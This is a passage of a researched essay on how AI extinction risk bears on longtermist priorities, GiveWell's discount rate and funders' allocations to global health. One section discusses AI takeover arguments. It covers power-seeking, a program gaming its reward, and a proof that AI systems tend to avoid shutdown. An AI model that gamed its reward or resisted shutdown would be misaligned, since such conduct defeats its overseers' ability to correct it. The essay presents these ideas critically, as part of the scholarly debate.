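The astronomer Carl Sagan thought the danger came from humanity gaining power faster than wisdom. Ord hopes that humanity will become more patient, prudent and united. Thorstad replies that if a country with 5% of the world's population cared about everybody instead of only its own citizens, it would have at most 20 times as much reason to prevent extinction, and that this increase is orders of magnitude too small. The comparison is loose, because a small increase in concern could produce a treaty that removes a large risk. But neither Sagan nor Ord explains why such a change should come soon.

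Economic growth might also make people safer. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's model, a society can spend on consumption or safety. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they shift spending towards safety and the risk eventually falls towards zero. Thorstad thinks this is among the best arguments for the hypothesis, but objects that consumption drives the risk in the model, whereas the main worries about AI and engineered pathogens come from new technology. Aschenbrenner also assumes that society divides its resources in the best possible way, but real countries have an incentive to leave safety to others. A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, an online version of Thorstad's argument, attributes the model's result to the assumption that safety research reduces risk exponentially and fast.

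Settling other planets would protect humanity against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the total risk from natural causes at only 1 in 10,000 over a century. An AI that had taken control of Earth could probably overcome a colony on Mars too. Settlements around distant stars would be safer, but humanity is at least many centuries from building them.

### Could safe AI end the danger?

Thorstad sets aside the argument that matters most here, that advanced AI could itself end the time of perils. A very capable AI that does what people want might detect engineered viruses, prevent wars and stop anyone from building a dangerous rival AI. Unlike growing wisdom or wealth, it could do this within decades.

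Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice*, a 2023 report by David Bernard, divides the wider case for putting existential risk first into 18 premises. Five of them concern whether AI would end the danger:

- The AI is capable enough to deal with every other existential risk.
- It also prevents the later development of AI with harmful goals.
- Its own goals stay acceptable indefinitely.
- No malicious person or group gains control of it.
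- No unknown danger appears that it cannot handle.

If each of the five had a 75% chance of being true, independently of the others, there would be a 24% chance that all five were true. At 50% each, it would be 3%. Assuming independence is too pessimistic, because an AI that can prevent wars can probably also stop dangerous rivals. Bernard makes a similar calculation for all 18 premises, but warns that multiplying long lists of probabilities can mislead and that some of the premises may be unnecessary.

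Making AI do what its developers intend would not be enough to make it safe. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that the basic danger is the power that superintelligence gives people, including easier access to destructive technologies. An obedient AI could help a terrorist as well as a doctor. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) list AI takeover, highly destructive technologies, concentrated power and the permanent entrenchment of particular values among the challenges of advanced AI.

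Preventing all these dangers could require constant surveillance and an authority that nobody can challenge. Rethink Priorities asks which freedoms people would have to give up, and how much loss of freedom would be too much. An AI powerful enough to keep extinction risk near zero for a million years could also keep a bad government in power for that long, which would be an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived. A safe transition to advanced AI could plausibly lower extinction risk a great deal, but a fall to 0.01% a century is much more speculative.

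Longtermists don't need to be confident in such a fall. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk drops to 0.1% after this century, and a 90% chance that it stays at 20%, should expect the 10% cut to gain about 2.1 centuries, which is 21 times the gain under constant risk. If the risk fell to one in a million per century, the same cut would gain 20,000 centuries, so even a 1% chance of that would add 200 centuries to the expected gain. Thorstad's result therefore makes the longtermist case depend on how much weight to give a small chance of an extremely long future, but doesn't refute it.

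### Foresight and tiny probabilities

Greaves and MacAskill name three weak points in their own case: the figures for what particular projects achieve, our ignorance of long-run effects, and the role of tiny probabilities.

Almost everything people do affects the far future in ways nobody can predict. A shopping trip can change who meets whom, so that centuries later different people are alive. Greaves and MacAskill reply that such effects are as likely to be good as bad, so they cancel out when people compare options. Work on extinction is different because its effects have a predictable direction. They also don't fade, since humanity would not evolve a second time.

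History suggests that people who try to help future generations can harm them instead. Greaves and MacAskill imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages, who might have spread Christianity by force when they could have done far more good by supporting science. They answer that people can act only on what they know, and that it would be too pessimistic to think AI safety work is as likely to do harm as good. But the expected benefit is small if harm is nearly as likely as good. If a project has a 55% chance of lowering the risk and a 45% chance of raising it by the same amount, its expected effect is a tenth of what certain success would achieve. Such close odds are a serious possibility, since Nielsen believes that much well-intentioned work on controlling AI speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities.

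The objection to acting on tiny probabilities is that it leads to fanaticism. Suppose somebody can either save 1,000 people for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 10^18. The gamble saves 1,000 times as many people on average, but anyone who takes it will almost certainly let 1,000 people die and save no one. Most people think it is at least permissible to save the 1,000.

It is difficult to find a theory that allows this without creating other problems. Greaves and MacAskill cite work by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas on a long series of gambles, each with a slightly lower chance of a much larger benefit than the one before. Anyone who prefers the first gamble to no gamble but rejects the last must either turn down an arbitrarily large improvement at some step because of a tiny drop in probability, or accept that one gamble can beat a second, and the second beat a third,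 without the first being better than the third.

Greaves and MacAskill also argue that the probabilities in their case are not so tiny. By their figures, $1 billion spent on AI safety has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe, and people wear seat belts to avoid risks of about one in a million. A $10,000 donation has a one in ten billion chance, which is more troubling. Small probabilities also affect the estimate of 10^24 future people, which relies on scenarios that may never happen. A government that uses this estimate to value a project's result could therefore be gambling on a remote possibility even if the project has a good chance of success.

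Even if the far future matters most, people might not have a duty to put it first. Some philosophers think that small benefits to many people cannot outweigh a large benefit to one. On that view, a grant that saves a child would take priority over one that very slightly improves each future person's prospects. Greaves and MacAskill reply that people can have a duty to vote or to fight in a just war, even though one person's contribution barely benefits any other individual. They concede that none of their examples involves giving up a chance to save many identified people. Moving a donation from malaria prevention to AI safety comes closer to that case, although donors and charities usually don't know which children the bed nets would save.

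The argument also applies only to small additions to current spending. Greaves and MacAskill are unsure whether it would still hold if the world already spent 10% of its income on the best long-term projects. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney find that the standard arguments support a minimal version of longtermism but leave open whether society should invest in such projects on a much larger scale. Shulman and Thornley think democratic governments cannot use the longtermist argument at all, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today. Their own cost-benefit case for preventing catastrophes counted only present-day Americans.

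### Social progress as a way to shape the future

Comparing the near-term benefits of bed nets with the long-term benefits of AI safety leaves out the long-term effects of social programmes. A healthier and better educated country may have more stable institutions, do more research and cooperate more with its neighbours. Greaves and MacAskill admit that distributing bed nets could be the best way to help the far future, but they consider it unlikely because it would be a suspicious coincidence if the programme that helps people most now also helped people most in the far future.

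The strength of this reply depends on whether we live in a time of perils, after which extinction risk will fall. On Greaves and MacAskill's lowest population estimate, the long-run effects of bed nets would have to be about 4,000 times as large as their immediate benefit to match AI safety. If the risk stays at 20% a century, those effects would only have to equal the immediate benefit.

Most social gains fade or spread until nobody can trace them, but some could last. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, an essay published by Forethought, MacAskill argues that much of what determines the future's value may be decided this century, mostly by things other than extinction or an AI takeover. In a post about the essay, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, he lists possible mechanisms, including institutions that AI enforces, a global concentration of power and the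 first people who never die of old age. If such mechanisms lock in the values of the time, it matters a great deal whether the societies that build them are democratic and treat poor people and minorities as equals. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) therefore presents improving the futures in which humanity survives as a complement to preventing extinction.

Concern for the far future strengthens the case for some social causes more than others. Protecting democracy or the rights of excluded groups could affect who controls advanced AI and for whose benefit. A malaria programme would act less directly, by making children healthier, which could make their country richer and give it more influence over how the world governs AI. Advanced AI could arrive before that happens. The far future is a reason to give political and moral progress more weight, but not to treat every social problem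 as equal in importance to extinction.

### If AI is less dangerous than it seems

A different challenge concerns the size of the risk. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (June 2026), Thorstad examines one of the main arguments that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Joe Carlsmith's version of the argument is that people will be able to build powerful AI systems that make and follow plans, and will have strong incentives to do so. It also holds that systems with the right goals will be much harder to build than systems that merely look safe, and that some of the unsafe ones will seek power and permanently disempower humanity.

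The argument relies on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that survival, money and other forms of power are useful for almost any goal. Thorstad points out that this claim is much weaker than the argument needs. Money would help most people achieve their goals, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. Anyone forecasting catastrophe has to show that AI systems would want power so much, and care so little about the consequences, that they would take it from all of humanity.

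Carlsmith and others argue that training could produce such systems by accident. Developers often reward an AI for something close to what they want, and the AI learns the wrong goal. In one experiment, a program rewarded for leaving no visibly dry tomato plants put a bucket over its head. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligence told to cure cancer quickly that gives everybody tumours to test treatments. Thorstad replies that modern language models understand far more about what people want. Asked whether it would do what Russell describes, OpenAI's GPT-4o refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

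That is weak evidence, because a model can give the right answer in a conversation and still act differently when it is pursuing a goal with real tools. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, long before the systems that now worry people. Thorstad makes a stronger point in noting that the known examples of mistaken goals fall well short of a desire to disempower humanity.

Thorstad also examines a proof by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) that, for most ways of assigning rewards to possible situations, the best strategy keeps options open. An AI that is shut down has no options left, so most assignments favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad objects that the proof counts possible goals without showing which ones training would produce. There are many more ways to harm an old lady than to help her across the street, but that doesn't make a decent person likely to harm her. The same mathematics implies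 that most AI systems would enter a large "Dreamland" of harmless states, such as counting sheep, and stay there for ever. If that prediction seems absurd, the prediction that they would avoid shutdown is also doubtful.

Thorstad concludes that doubts about the risk from AI may make work on poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive. The paper shows that some leading arguments for the risk have gaps, but it doesn't show that the risk is low. It also leaves out other routes to extinction. For example, people could use an obedient AI to design a pathogen, and that danger doesn't depend on any AI seeking power.

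How much these doubts should change a donor's giving depends on the donor's other views. For a donor who counts only people alive today, lowering the estimated risk from 10% to 1% makes each life saved through AI safety ten times as expensive, if the work still removes the same share of the risk. That could easily make malaria prevention the better choice. Longtermists who accept Greaves and MacAskill's figures have much less reason to change their giving. Those figures are already based on a risk of only 0.1%, and even with the lowest population estimate, the risk would have to fall to about 1 in 4 million before bed nets were as cost-effective.

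Doubts about AI risk also make other work on extinction more valuable, because humanity can expect a longer future. Suppose Ord's figures held in every century: a total risk of 1 in 6, with 10 percentage points from AI and 3 from engineered pandemics. In Thorstad's constant-risk model, cutting this century's pandemic risk by a tenth would be worth about 0.018 centuries. If the risk from AI were only one point, the total would fall to about 7.7%, and the same cut would be worth 0.039 centuries. A longtermist who stopped worrying about AI might therefore move money to pandemic prevention before poverty relief.

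## Which social programmes gain or lose, and what have funders done?

Many donors will keep funding health and poverty programmes whatever they conclude about future generations, but AI can change which of those programmes do the most good. It could cause extinction, or it could bring *abundance*, making people so rich that few need the programmes' help. Both possibilities favour quick relief over investments that are slow to produce benefits, but they have opposite effects on the value of saving a child's life.

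### Fast and slow programmes

The table shows how much of each programme's value would disappear in two separate cases: a 1% chance of extinction each year, and a 1% chance each year of abundance, after which extra income is worthless. No other discounting is applied, and the timings are simplified assumptions.

| Programme | When the benefits arrive | Lost to extinction | Lost to abundance |
|---|---|---|---|
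| Bed nets | 60 more years of life for a child saved now | 25% | Nothing, and perhaps a gain |
| Cash transfers | Extra spending in years 1 to 10 | 5% | 5% |
| Deworming | Higher earnings in years 8 to 47 | 24% | 24% |
| Schooling | Higher earnings in years 12 to 51 | 27% | 27% |
| Institution-building | Better public services in years 10 to 59 | 29% | Between 29% and a gain |

Cash transfers lose the least value because families use the money soon. Deworming loses more because most of its estimated value comes from treated children earning more as adults. The main evidence is a trial in Kenya, which, according to *GiveWell's updated estimate of deworming and decay*, measured incomes about 10, 15 and 20 years after treatment.

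Bed nets prevent deaths within a few years, but if the benefit of saving a child is counted as the 60 years of life that follow, extinction in 2050 would destroy most of it. By this measure, at a 1% yearly risk of extinction, saving a child loses about as much value as deworming does.

Abundance could make the same child's life more valuable. A commenter on *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines*, a 2022 post about transformative AI (TAI), suggested that children saved by charities might live longer and better lives after TAI arrives. On that view, a donor should discount life-saving programmes only for extinction or global catastrophe. If a child had a 10% chance of living another 200 years instead of 60 thanks to new medicine, their expected remaining years would rise from 60 to 74. That gain is nearly as large as the loss from a 1% yearly extinction risk. A donor who values every prevented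 death equally, however long the person then lives, would ignore both effects.

Institution-building is the hardest of the five to judge. A competent tax authority or health ministry takes years to create, so this work would lose the most value if humanity went extinct. But if AI brings great wealth, a country's institutions may determine whether poor people receive any of it.

### GiveWell's 4%

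GiveWell uses a discount rate to compare programmes that raise incomes at different times. In an internal note, GiveWell (2020) set the rate at 4% a year, made up of three parts:

- 1.7% because people will probably be richer later, so extra income will help them less.
- 0.9% because money received early can bring other benefits that build up over time, such as better nutrition and less stress.
- 1.4% for "temporal uncertainty", the chance that something stops the benefits from arriving. The examples are major changes in economic structure, catastrophe and political instability.

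The total included nothing for impatience. One researcher set the 1.4% by judgment, and a colleague thought the total should be 6% but accepted 4% as reasonable.

The 1.4% covers both extinction and abundance, along with wars and other upheavals. Combining them works for deworming if each would eliminate the extra earnings. It would be a mistake for a life-saving programme, because extinction would cut the child's life short while abundance might extend it. In 2020 GiveWell avoided this problem by not discounting prevented deaths at all, which also meant ignoring extinction.

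*GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines* argued that 1.4% was much too low for the yearly chance of any event that would wipe out a programme's benefits. The post used two forecasts from 2022. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, gave transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, which implies a yearly chance of 3.8%. The median date in a survey of 738 experts was 2059, which implies 1.9%. A yearly chance of 1.4% gives only a 22% chance of any benefit-ending event by 2040.

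The post's total discount rate, which allows for other upheavals, was about 7% using Cotra's forecast and 5% using the survey. Deworming would lose 19% of its estimated value at 5% and 45–46% at 7%. The timing in the table above gives almost the same results. One unit of extra income a year from year 8 to year 47 is worth 15.0 units today at 4%, 12.2 at 5% and 8.3 at 7%. A 50% chance of transformative AI within ten years from now implies a rate of about 6.7% a year for AI alone, which would bring the total to around 10% and reduce deworming's value by two thirds.

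These calculations assume that deworming stops being useful on the day transformative AI arrives. A commenter objected that AI might take years to affect the poorest countries, and the post's author agreed that this weakened the conclusion. If such a delay meant that the extra three percentage points applied only from year 16 onwards, deworming would lose about 19% instead of 45%.

*GiveWell misuses discount rates*, a companion post by the same author, points out that averaging the results at several possible discount rates gives distant benefits more value than using the average rate, as with uncertain hazard rates. If 2% and 6% are equally likely, the income stream above is worth 16.9 units on average, compared with 15.0 at 4%. The post put the possible gain for deworming at more than 10%.

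#### Does wealth make a pay rise worthless?

Whether abundance would wipe out deworming's benefits also depends on how those benefits grow as incomes rise. GiveWell models the gain in earnings as a percentage of income. The next table shows how much of its original value a small gain in income would keep if AI made everybody ten times richer. As in the Treasury's formula, μ measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer.

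| Effect of deworming | μ = 1 | μ = 1.59 |
|---|---|---|
| Raises income by a fixed percentage | 100% | 26% |
| Raises income by a fixed number of dollars | 10% | 3% |

If μ is 1, a 10% pay rise is worth as much to a rich person as to a poor one, so abundance alone does not make deworming less valuable. GiveWell used 1.59 to calculate its discount rate, but its models otherwise treat a given percentage rise in income as equally valuable at every income, which implies a μ of 1. A bigger threat to deworming's value may be that machines will do most of the work, so better health will no longer raise workers' earnings.

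In 2023, GiveWell commissioned the research organisation Rethink Priorities to review its discount rate. In *A review of GiveWell's discount rate*, Kudymowa and Hu recommended 4.3%, mainly because they expected incomes to grow by 3.3% a year instead of 3%. They also noticed GiveWell's two values of μ. If GiveWell used 1 throughout, its rate would fall to 2.3%, which would raise the value of deworming by far more than the move to 4.3% would lower it.

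GiveWell spent little time on the 1.4% for temporal uncertainty and kept it with low confidence. It judged the rate roughly in line with the 0.1% to 2.3% used by other organisations with links to *effective altruism*, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with the money and time available. But most of those rates cover only catastrophes. Open Philanthropy, for example, used 0.225% a year for benefits more than 25 years away, which spreads Toby Ord's 1 in 6 over about 80 years. GiveWell's 1.4% also has to cover any transformation of the economy, good or bad, so its similarity to those rates is weak evidence that it is high enough.

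Kudymowa and Hu reported that GiveWell was by then discounting health benefits at 1.4%, unlike in the 2020 note. They tentatively supported a lower rate for health than for income. The critic who wrote the two posts complained that the review omitted the argument for using several possible rates. Rethink Priorities replied that the argument was valid but outside the scope it had agreed with GiveWell.

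The Unjournal, which pays experts to evaluate research in public, published evaluations of the review in January 2026. The evaluations still used 4% as GiveWell's rate. Kuruc, Jamison and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, report broad agreement on ignoring impatience and disagreement about health and μ. They also pass on a warning against comparing GiveWell's 4% directly with rates applied to money. Because GiveWell discounts percentage gains, its 4% is equivalent to more than 7% on a fixed sum of money (2.3% + 1.59 × 3% = 7.1%). GiveWell is therefore less patient than a government that discounts money at 5%.

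The evaluators did not think anyone could choose precisely between discount rates of 4% and 4.3%. *Evaluation 1 (brief) of "A review of GiveWell's discount rate"* (2026) supports 4.3% but describes enormous uncertainty about the inputs. *Evaluation 2 of "A review of GiveWell's discount rate"* (2026) considers either number reasonable and the difference unimportant, since the right rates for two regions probably differ by at least 0.3 points. The AI dispute involves differences ten times as large as the gap between 4% and 4.3%.

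A higher discount rate matters most to donors if it changes the ranking of programmes. Joshi, reviewing the rate for the charity analysts SoGive in 2022, calculated that raising it from 4% to 5% would lower the estimated value of deworming by 17–18%, bed nets by 4.8% and cash transfers by 2.3%. Bed nets are affected because GiveWell also credits them with raising the later earnings of children who avoid malaria. On these figures, deworming would need to be valued about 15% above bed nets at the 4% rate to stay ahead at 5%. A small correction for AI could therefore reverse a close decision between deworming and bed nets, but it would have little effect on the choice between bed nets and cash transfers.

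### Would abundance reach the poor?

The case against slow programmes depends on AI's wealth reaching the people those programmes serve, and doing so early. Participants debated this in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *Should recent ai progress change the plans of people* working on global health. Its author expected very rapid growth and thought donors should be much less excited about deworming and other ways of raising incomes over decades. One critic replied that industrialisation and computing had not lifted everyone equally. The author answered that the Industrial Revolution had probably done more against poverty than any known health programme. The critic agreed that its overall effect was good but pointed out that it had taken a long time. On this view, the case for deworming depends on when AI improves the lives of the people treated, which could be decades after its invention.

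Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026) examines the question using three explanations of why some countries stay poor.

One is geography, because tropical diseases, heat and poor soil make people less productive. AI looks most useful here. Neglected tropical diseases cause about 12% of the global disease burden but receive less than 1% of research spending, and AI could make drugs and vaccines for them much cheaper to find. It could also improve weather forecasts for farmers. But a new test for tuberculosis still needs a clinic, a trained worker and a supply of medicine. Rethink Priorities compares such tools to mobile money in East Africa, which reduced poverty and helped families through bad years without clearly making whole economies more productive.

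Another explanation is bad government. AI could help an honest tax authority find fraud, but it could also give an authoritarian ruler cheap surveillance, making it easier to hold on to power without improving anybody's life. Rulers have often paid for schools and clinics partly because they needed productive workers, and automation may weaken that motive. Demand for the minerals in computing equipment could make matters worse by enriching the same elites. The Democratic Republic of the Congo supplies most of the world's cobalt but is still one of the poorest countries.

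The last explanation concerns trade. Low-wage manufacturing for export has been the most reliable route out of poverty, and automation in rich countries may close it. Other AI systems threaten service jobs, the obvious alternative. Schooling could then lose value even if AI brings no abundance, because better educated workers would have fewer good jobs to move into.

Rethink Priorities concludes that the constraints AI is most likely to relax "may not be the binding constraints on long-run development". This is a good reason not to assume that growth in California will make deworming in Kenya pointless. The argument is weaker against the most extreme forecasts, because if the world economy grew tenfold, rich countries could end extreme poverty with a tiny fraction of their income, even if poor countries' economies never caught up.

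They would still have to choose to do so, and recent experience is discouraging. Aid fell by more than 20% in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving (2026), formerly Open Philanthropy. The Gates Foundation is spending at least $1 billion over two years on AI tools for health workers, farmers and teachers, but its chief executive, Mark Suzman, doesn't think greater efficiency from AI can make up for the billions that governments have cut (Bishop, 2026, *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health*).

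If abundance comes late or doesn't reach poor people, deworming keeps most of its value and institution-building may become more important. Rethink Priorities recommends that funders give more attention to trade, mineral supply chains and governments' capacity to regulate AI, while continuing to fund ordinary health programmes.

### Coefficient Giving's billion

The clearest example of a large funder changing its plans came in July 2026, when Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 allocation to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). That was nearly as much as it had committed over the previous decade. Coefficient Giving works mainly with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

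Coefficient Giving lowered its bar for global health and wellbeing grants so that it could spend more. The old bar was about 2,000x, meaning that a dollar had to do as much good as giving $2,000 to somebody earning $50,000 a year. The new bar is about 1,000x, which for a health programme means saving a year of healthy life for $100. GiveWell had already lowered its bar from eight times its benchmark to six times, and GiveWell (2026) describes that benchmark as similar in value to cash transfers, its earlier standard. On GiveWell's scale, Coefficient Giving's new bar is about 4.5. Since GiveWell was turning down programmes better than the worst ones Coefficient Giving would now accept, moving money to GiveWell would save more lives at no extra cost.

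The main reason for the increase was an expectation that much more money is coming. Suppose a charity can save a life for $4,000 today, but other donors will soon pay for its best opportunities and leave only those that cost $8,000 per life. A funder with money for both years should spend more of it now. Charities also need time to hire staff and expand before they can use much larger sums. *Request for Proposals* (Budiman, 2026) gives the same two reasons for the increase, which Coefficient Giving was still calling a temporary surge in September.

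AI was a secondary reason. Coefficient Giving expects that transformative AI, "if navigated safely", could make the world far richer and reduce the need for health and development aid. A funder who thinks this is likely or near has a reason to spend a fixed budget sooner. The argument depends on that increase in wealth, and the announcement doesn't mention the possibility that the recipients might not survive. The two executives involved, Alexander Berger and Otis Reid, have different timelines for AI. A third reason was that Good Ventures had long wanted to spend faster.

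AI may have influenced funders more by supplying money than by giving them a reason to hurry. Coefficient Giving writes that the future funding depends on "extremely volatile assets" and may never arrive. It doesn't name the assets, but they probably include shares in AI companies. IHP's *The new global health philanthropists are in a hurry to do good* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI plan to list on the stock market, that Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and that observers expect tens of billions of dollars to go to charity. The link is explicit in one case, the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), which announced in October that proceeds from such investments would go to bed nets. If the AI boom collapsed, the expected money would shrink even if nobody changed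 their mind about extinction.

On 30 November, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) announced a further $1.5 billion for GiveWell's main programmes in 2027 and $2 billion for malaria over two years. That brought the total for 2026 to 2028 to $4.5 billion. Reid says the reasoning is largely the same as in July, but now gives Tuna and Moskovitz's wish to spend faster as the main reason, supported by the points about future money and growing charities. He does not list AI as a reason, so it would be wrong to treat the $4.5 billion as a bet on extinction, and even its connection to abundance is loose.

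The effect on charities is large whatever the motive. *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports that GiveWell made $418 million in grants in 2025 and expected to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026. Some of the new money went to a $276 million grant for bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, including $212 million from Coefficient Giving.

Much of this is fast relief, but Coefficient Giving hasn't abandoned slow programmes. In September it launched a $165 million fund, with other donors, to help poorer countries run their health systems as aid falls. In December it launched a $135 million fund to find new uses for old medicines. Kennedy and Klemin (2026), in *Announcing the Generic Drug Repurposing Fund*, expect to concentrate on the late-stage trials needed to change treatment guidelines. Such trials can take years to help a patient. A funder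 certain that AI would soon make this work useless would not have started either fund.

Coefficient Giving's most direct response to AI within global health was a smaller call for proposals. fundsforNGOs' *RFPs* (2026) describes it as seeking projects that would improve health and incomes in a world that transformative AI might reshape, with a deadline of 21 August. The call offered $10 million to $30 million in total, in grants ranging from under $100,000 to $10 million. Research, new institutions, policy work and infrastructure were eligible. The upper total is 3% of the $1 billion, though a call for new ideas is naturally smaller than a budget for buying nets.

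Some people who expect transformative AI think donors should save their money instead of giving it now. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a conversation about early-stage research, William MacAskill and Tom Davidson discuss why investments might return 10 to 100 times their value, and why most philanthropic money might do more good during a rapid acceleration in AI than before it. With a tenfold return, a donor would do more good by waiting if a dollar given later did, on average, more than a tenth as much good as a dollar given now. Extinction would lower that average because saved money would then help nobody. Abundance would also lower it for a donor who wanted to relieve poverty. A donor who hoped to influence how AI develops could find better uses for the money later, so the case for saving is much stronger for that donor than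 for one who would buy bed nets.

### Forty per cent off everything else

Rethink Priorities lowers its cost-effectiveness estimates for all work outside AI by 40% in its Cross-Cause Fund, which divides donations among global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks. The cut is meant to account for the risk of extinction and the chance that AI makes today's charities less useful or irrelevant.

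The 40% discount is an informal estimate, not the output of a model. A member of the team asked several people who work on AI or on comparing causes, including some at AI companies, what discount seemed right, then combined their answers with personal judgment. The team would like to replace this with a formal survey or a structured panel of experts, which would be an improvement, but the exact number matters little. When a reader questioned giving 46% of the money to ordinary animal welfare projects, the team replied that even a 90% cut would not send much more to AI.

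*Worldview diversification* is part of the explanation. A donor who is unsure which moral and factual outlook is right can divide the money among several plausible ones and spend each share on what is best according to that outlook. Open Philanthropy made the practice well known, and Cotra discusses how the organisation balanced the outlooks it found most plausible in 80,000 Hours' *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*. The idea also came up in Coefficient Giving's July decision. Berger saw GiveWell's safer, better-evidenced grants as a modestly valuable way to diversify, while Reid thought the funding bars already accounted for that benefit.

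An invented example shows why a discount can have little effect on such a fund. The fund allocates half its money under an outlook that relies only on measured effects. Under this outlook, $1 million of bed nets scores 250 and the same amount of AI safety research scores 5, because long shots get little weight. The fund allocates the other half under an outlook that accepts long shots, and there AI safety research scores 1,000.

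| Cut to work outside AI | Bed nets, cautious half | AI safety, cautious half | Bed nets, bold half | AI safety, bold half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 5 | 250 | 1,000 |
| 40% | 150 | 5 | 150 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 25 | 5 | 25 | 1,000 |

In every row, the cautious half of the money goes to bed nets and the bold half goes to AI safety, so the allocation doesn't change. The discount would have to exceed 98% before the cautious half went to AI safety. A donor who instead averaged the two outlooks' scores would give everything to AI safety from the start. The real fund also allows for diminishing returns, and its allocation does shift somewhat. A larger discount even reduces the total for global catastrophic risks, because it also applies to work on pandemics and nuclear weapons.

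This makes the fund's allocation robust to mistakes about AI's effect on other charities. The allocation could still be wrong, because it depends on how much money each outlook gets and how much weight each places on projects that are unlikely to succeed. Someone who gave the cautious outlook a tenth of the money instead of half would get a very different fund, whatever the discount.

A single cut also doesn't account for when benefits arrive. A 5% yearly chance that AI wipes out a benefit would remove 40% of the value of a benefit ten years away. At that rate, the cash transfers in the first table would lose 24% of their value and deworming 71%, so a flat 40% cut would be too large for cash and too small for deworming. The problem may be smaller in practice because the fund gives its money to other funds that choose the projects, and Rethink Priorities expects them to adapt as AI changes.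 Rethink Priorities has also said that a future version could separate charities becoming less effective from the chance that their benefits never arrive, and account for when each would happen in each field.

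## Does concern about AI extinction draw attention away from present problems?

Critics of extinction warnings argue that attention, money and political time are limited, so talk of extinction leaves less of them for addressing present harms. The effect they describe would be less deliberate than a fund's decision to cut its estimates for everything outside AI, where donors can check how the money moves.

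Concern about AI extinction might draw attention away from other harms from AI, such as biased decisions, deepfakes and lost jobs, or from social problems that mostly have other causes, such as poverty and disease. Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the other. For example, a newspaper could replace its stories about biased software with stories about extinction and still print as much about hunger as before.

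### The charge from 2023 to 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), who had co-written "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper criticising large language models, replied three days later in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They objected that the letter steered the discussion towards imaginary "powerful digital minds" and addressed none of the harms AI was already causing, such as the exploitation of workers, massive data theft, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands.

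That May, AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The journal *Nature* responded in June with an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

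Both of these concern other harms from AI. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) went further, comparing extinction with the pandemic, the war in Ukraine and climate change. It argued that global priorities should be urgent as well as important, and that industry leaders who thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone should shut down their data centres. But a danger that is years away can still be urgent if preparing for it takes years. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) describes longtermism as giving the probability of extinction more weight than present improvements such as building a hospital. Strong longtermists believe roughly this about how to spend an additional dollar, but that doesn't show that their views have prevented any hospital from being built.

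Warnings from AI companies in September 2026 revived the argument. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, calls talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way to not address" AI's known harms. She finds the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, thinks a constant focus on end-of-the-world scenarios has made the situation worse. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Timnit Gebru accuses company leaders of marketing unreliable systems as superintelligent while lobbying to police themselves. She calls this "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of the rules that should restrain it.

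These critics give good reasons to think that extinction talk suits AI companies, but it may not distract anyone from present problems. The opposition that Lennard describes was growing despite years of such talk. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports a poll in which 72% of respondents opposed an AI data centre in their community.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into causal steps and questions each one. One version holds that extinction talk increases hype and investment in AI, which then distracts people from present harms. But ChatGPT may have caused the investment, which may in turn have caused the worry about extinction. Even if extinction talk did attract investment, it is not obvious why that would stop anyone from dealing with bias or job losses. The paper gives more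 weight to the role of technology executives, who could well distract from present harms by resisting regulation and promoting self-regulation, though it is less clear that they need talk of extinction to do so.

Even if concern about AI extinction draws attention away from present problems, that isn't necessarily a mistake. If AI has a several per cent chance of killing everybody, some attention ought to move towards it. Gebru and Marcus think the danger is exaggerated, and if they are right, even a small diversion is a waste. Much of the disagreement about distraction is therefore about how large the risk is.

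### An experiment on 10,800 people

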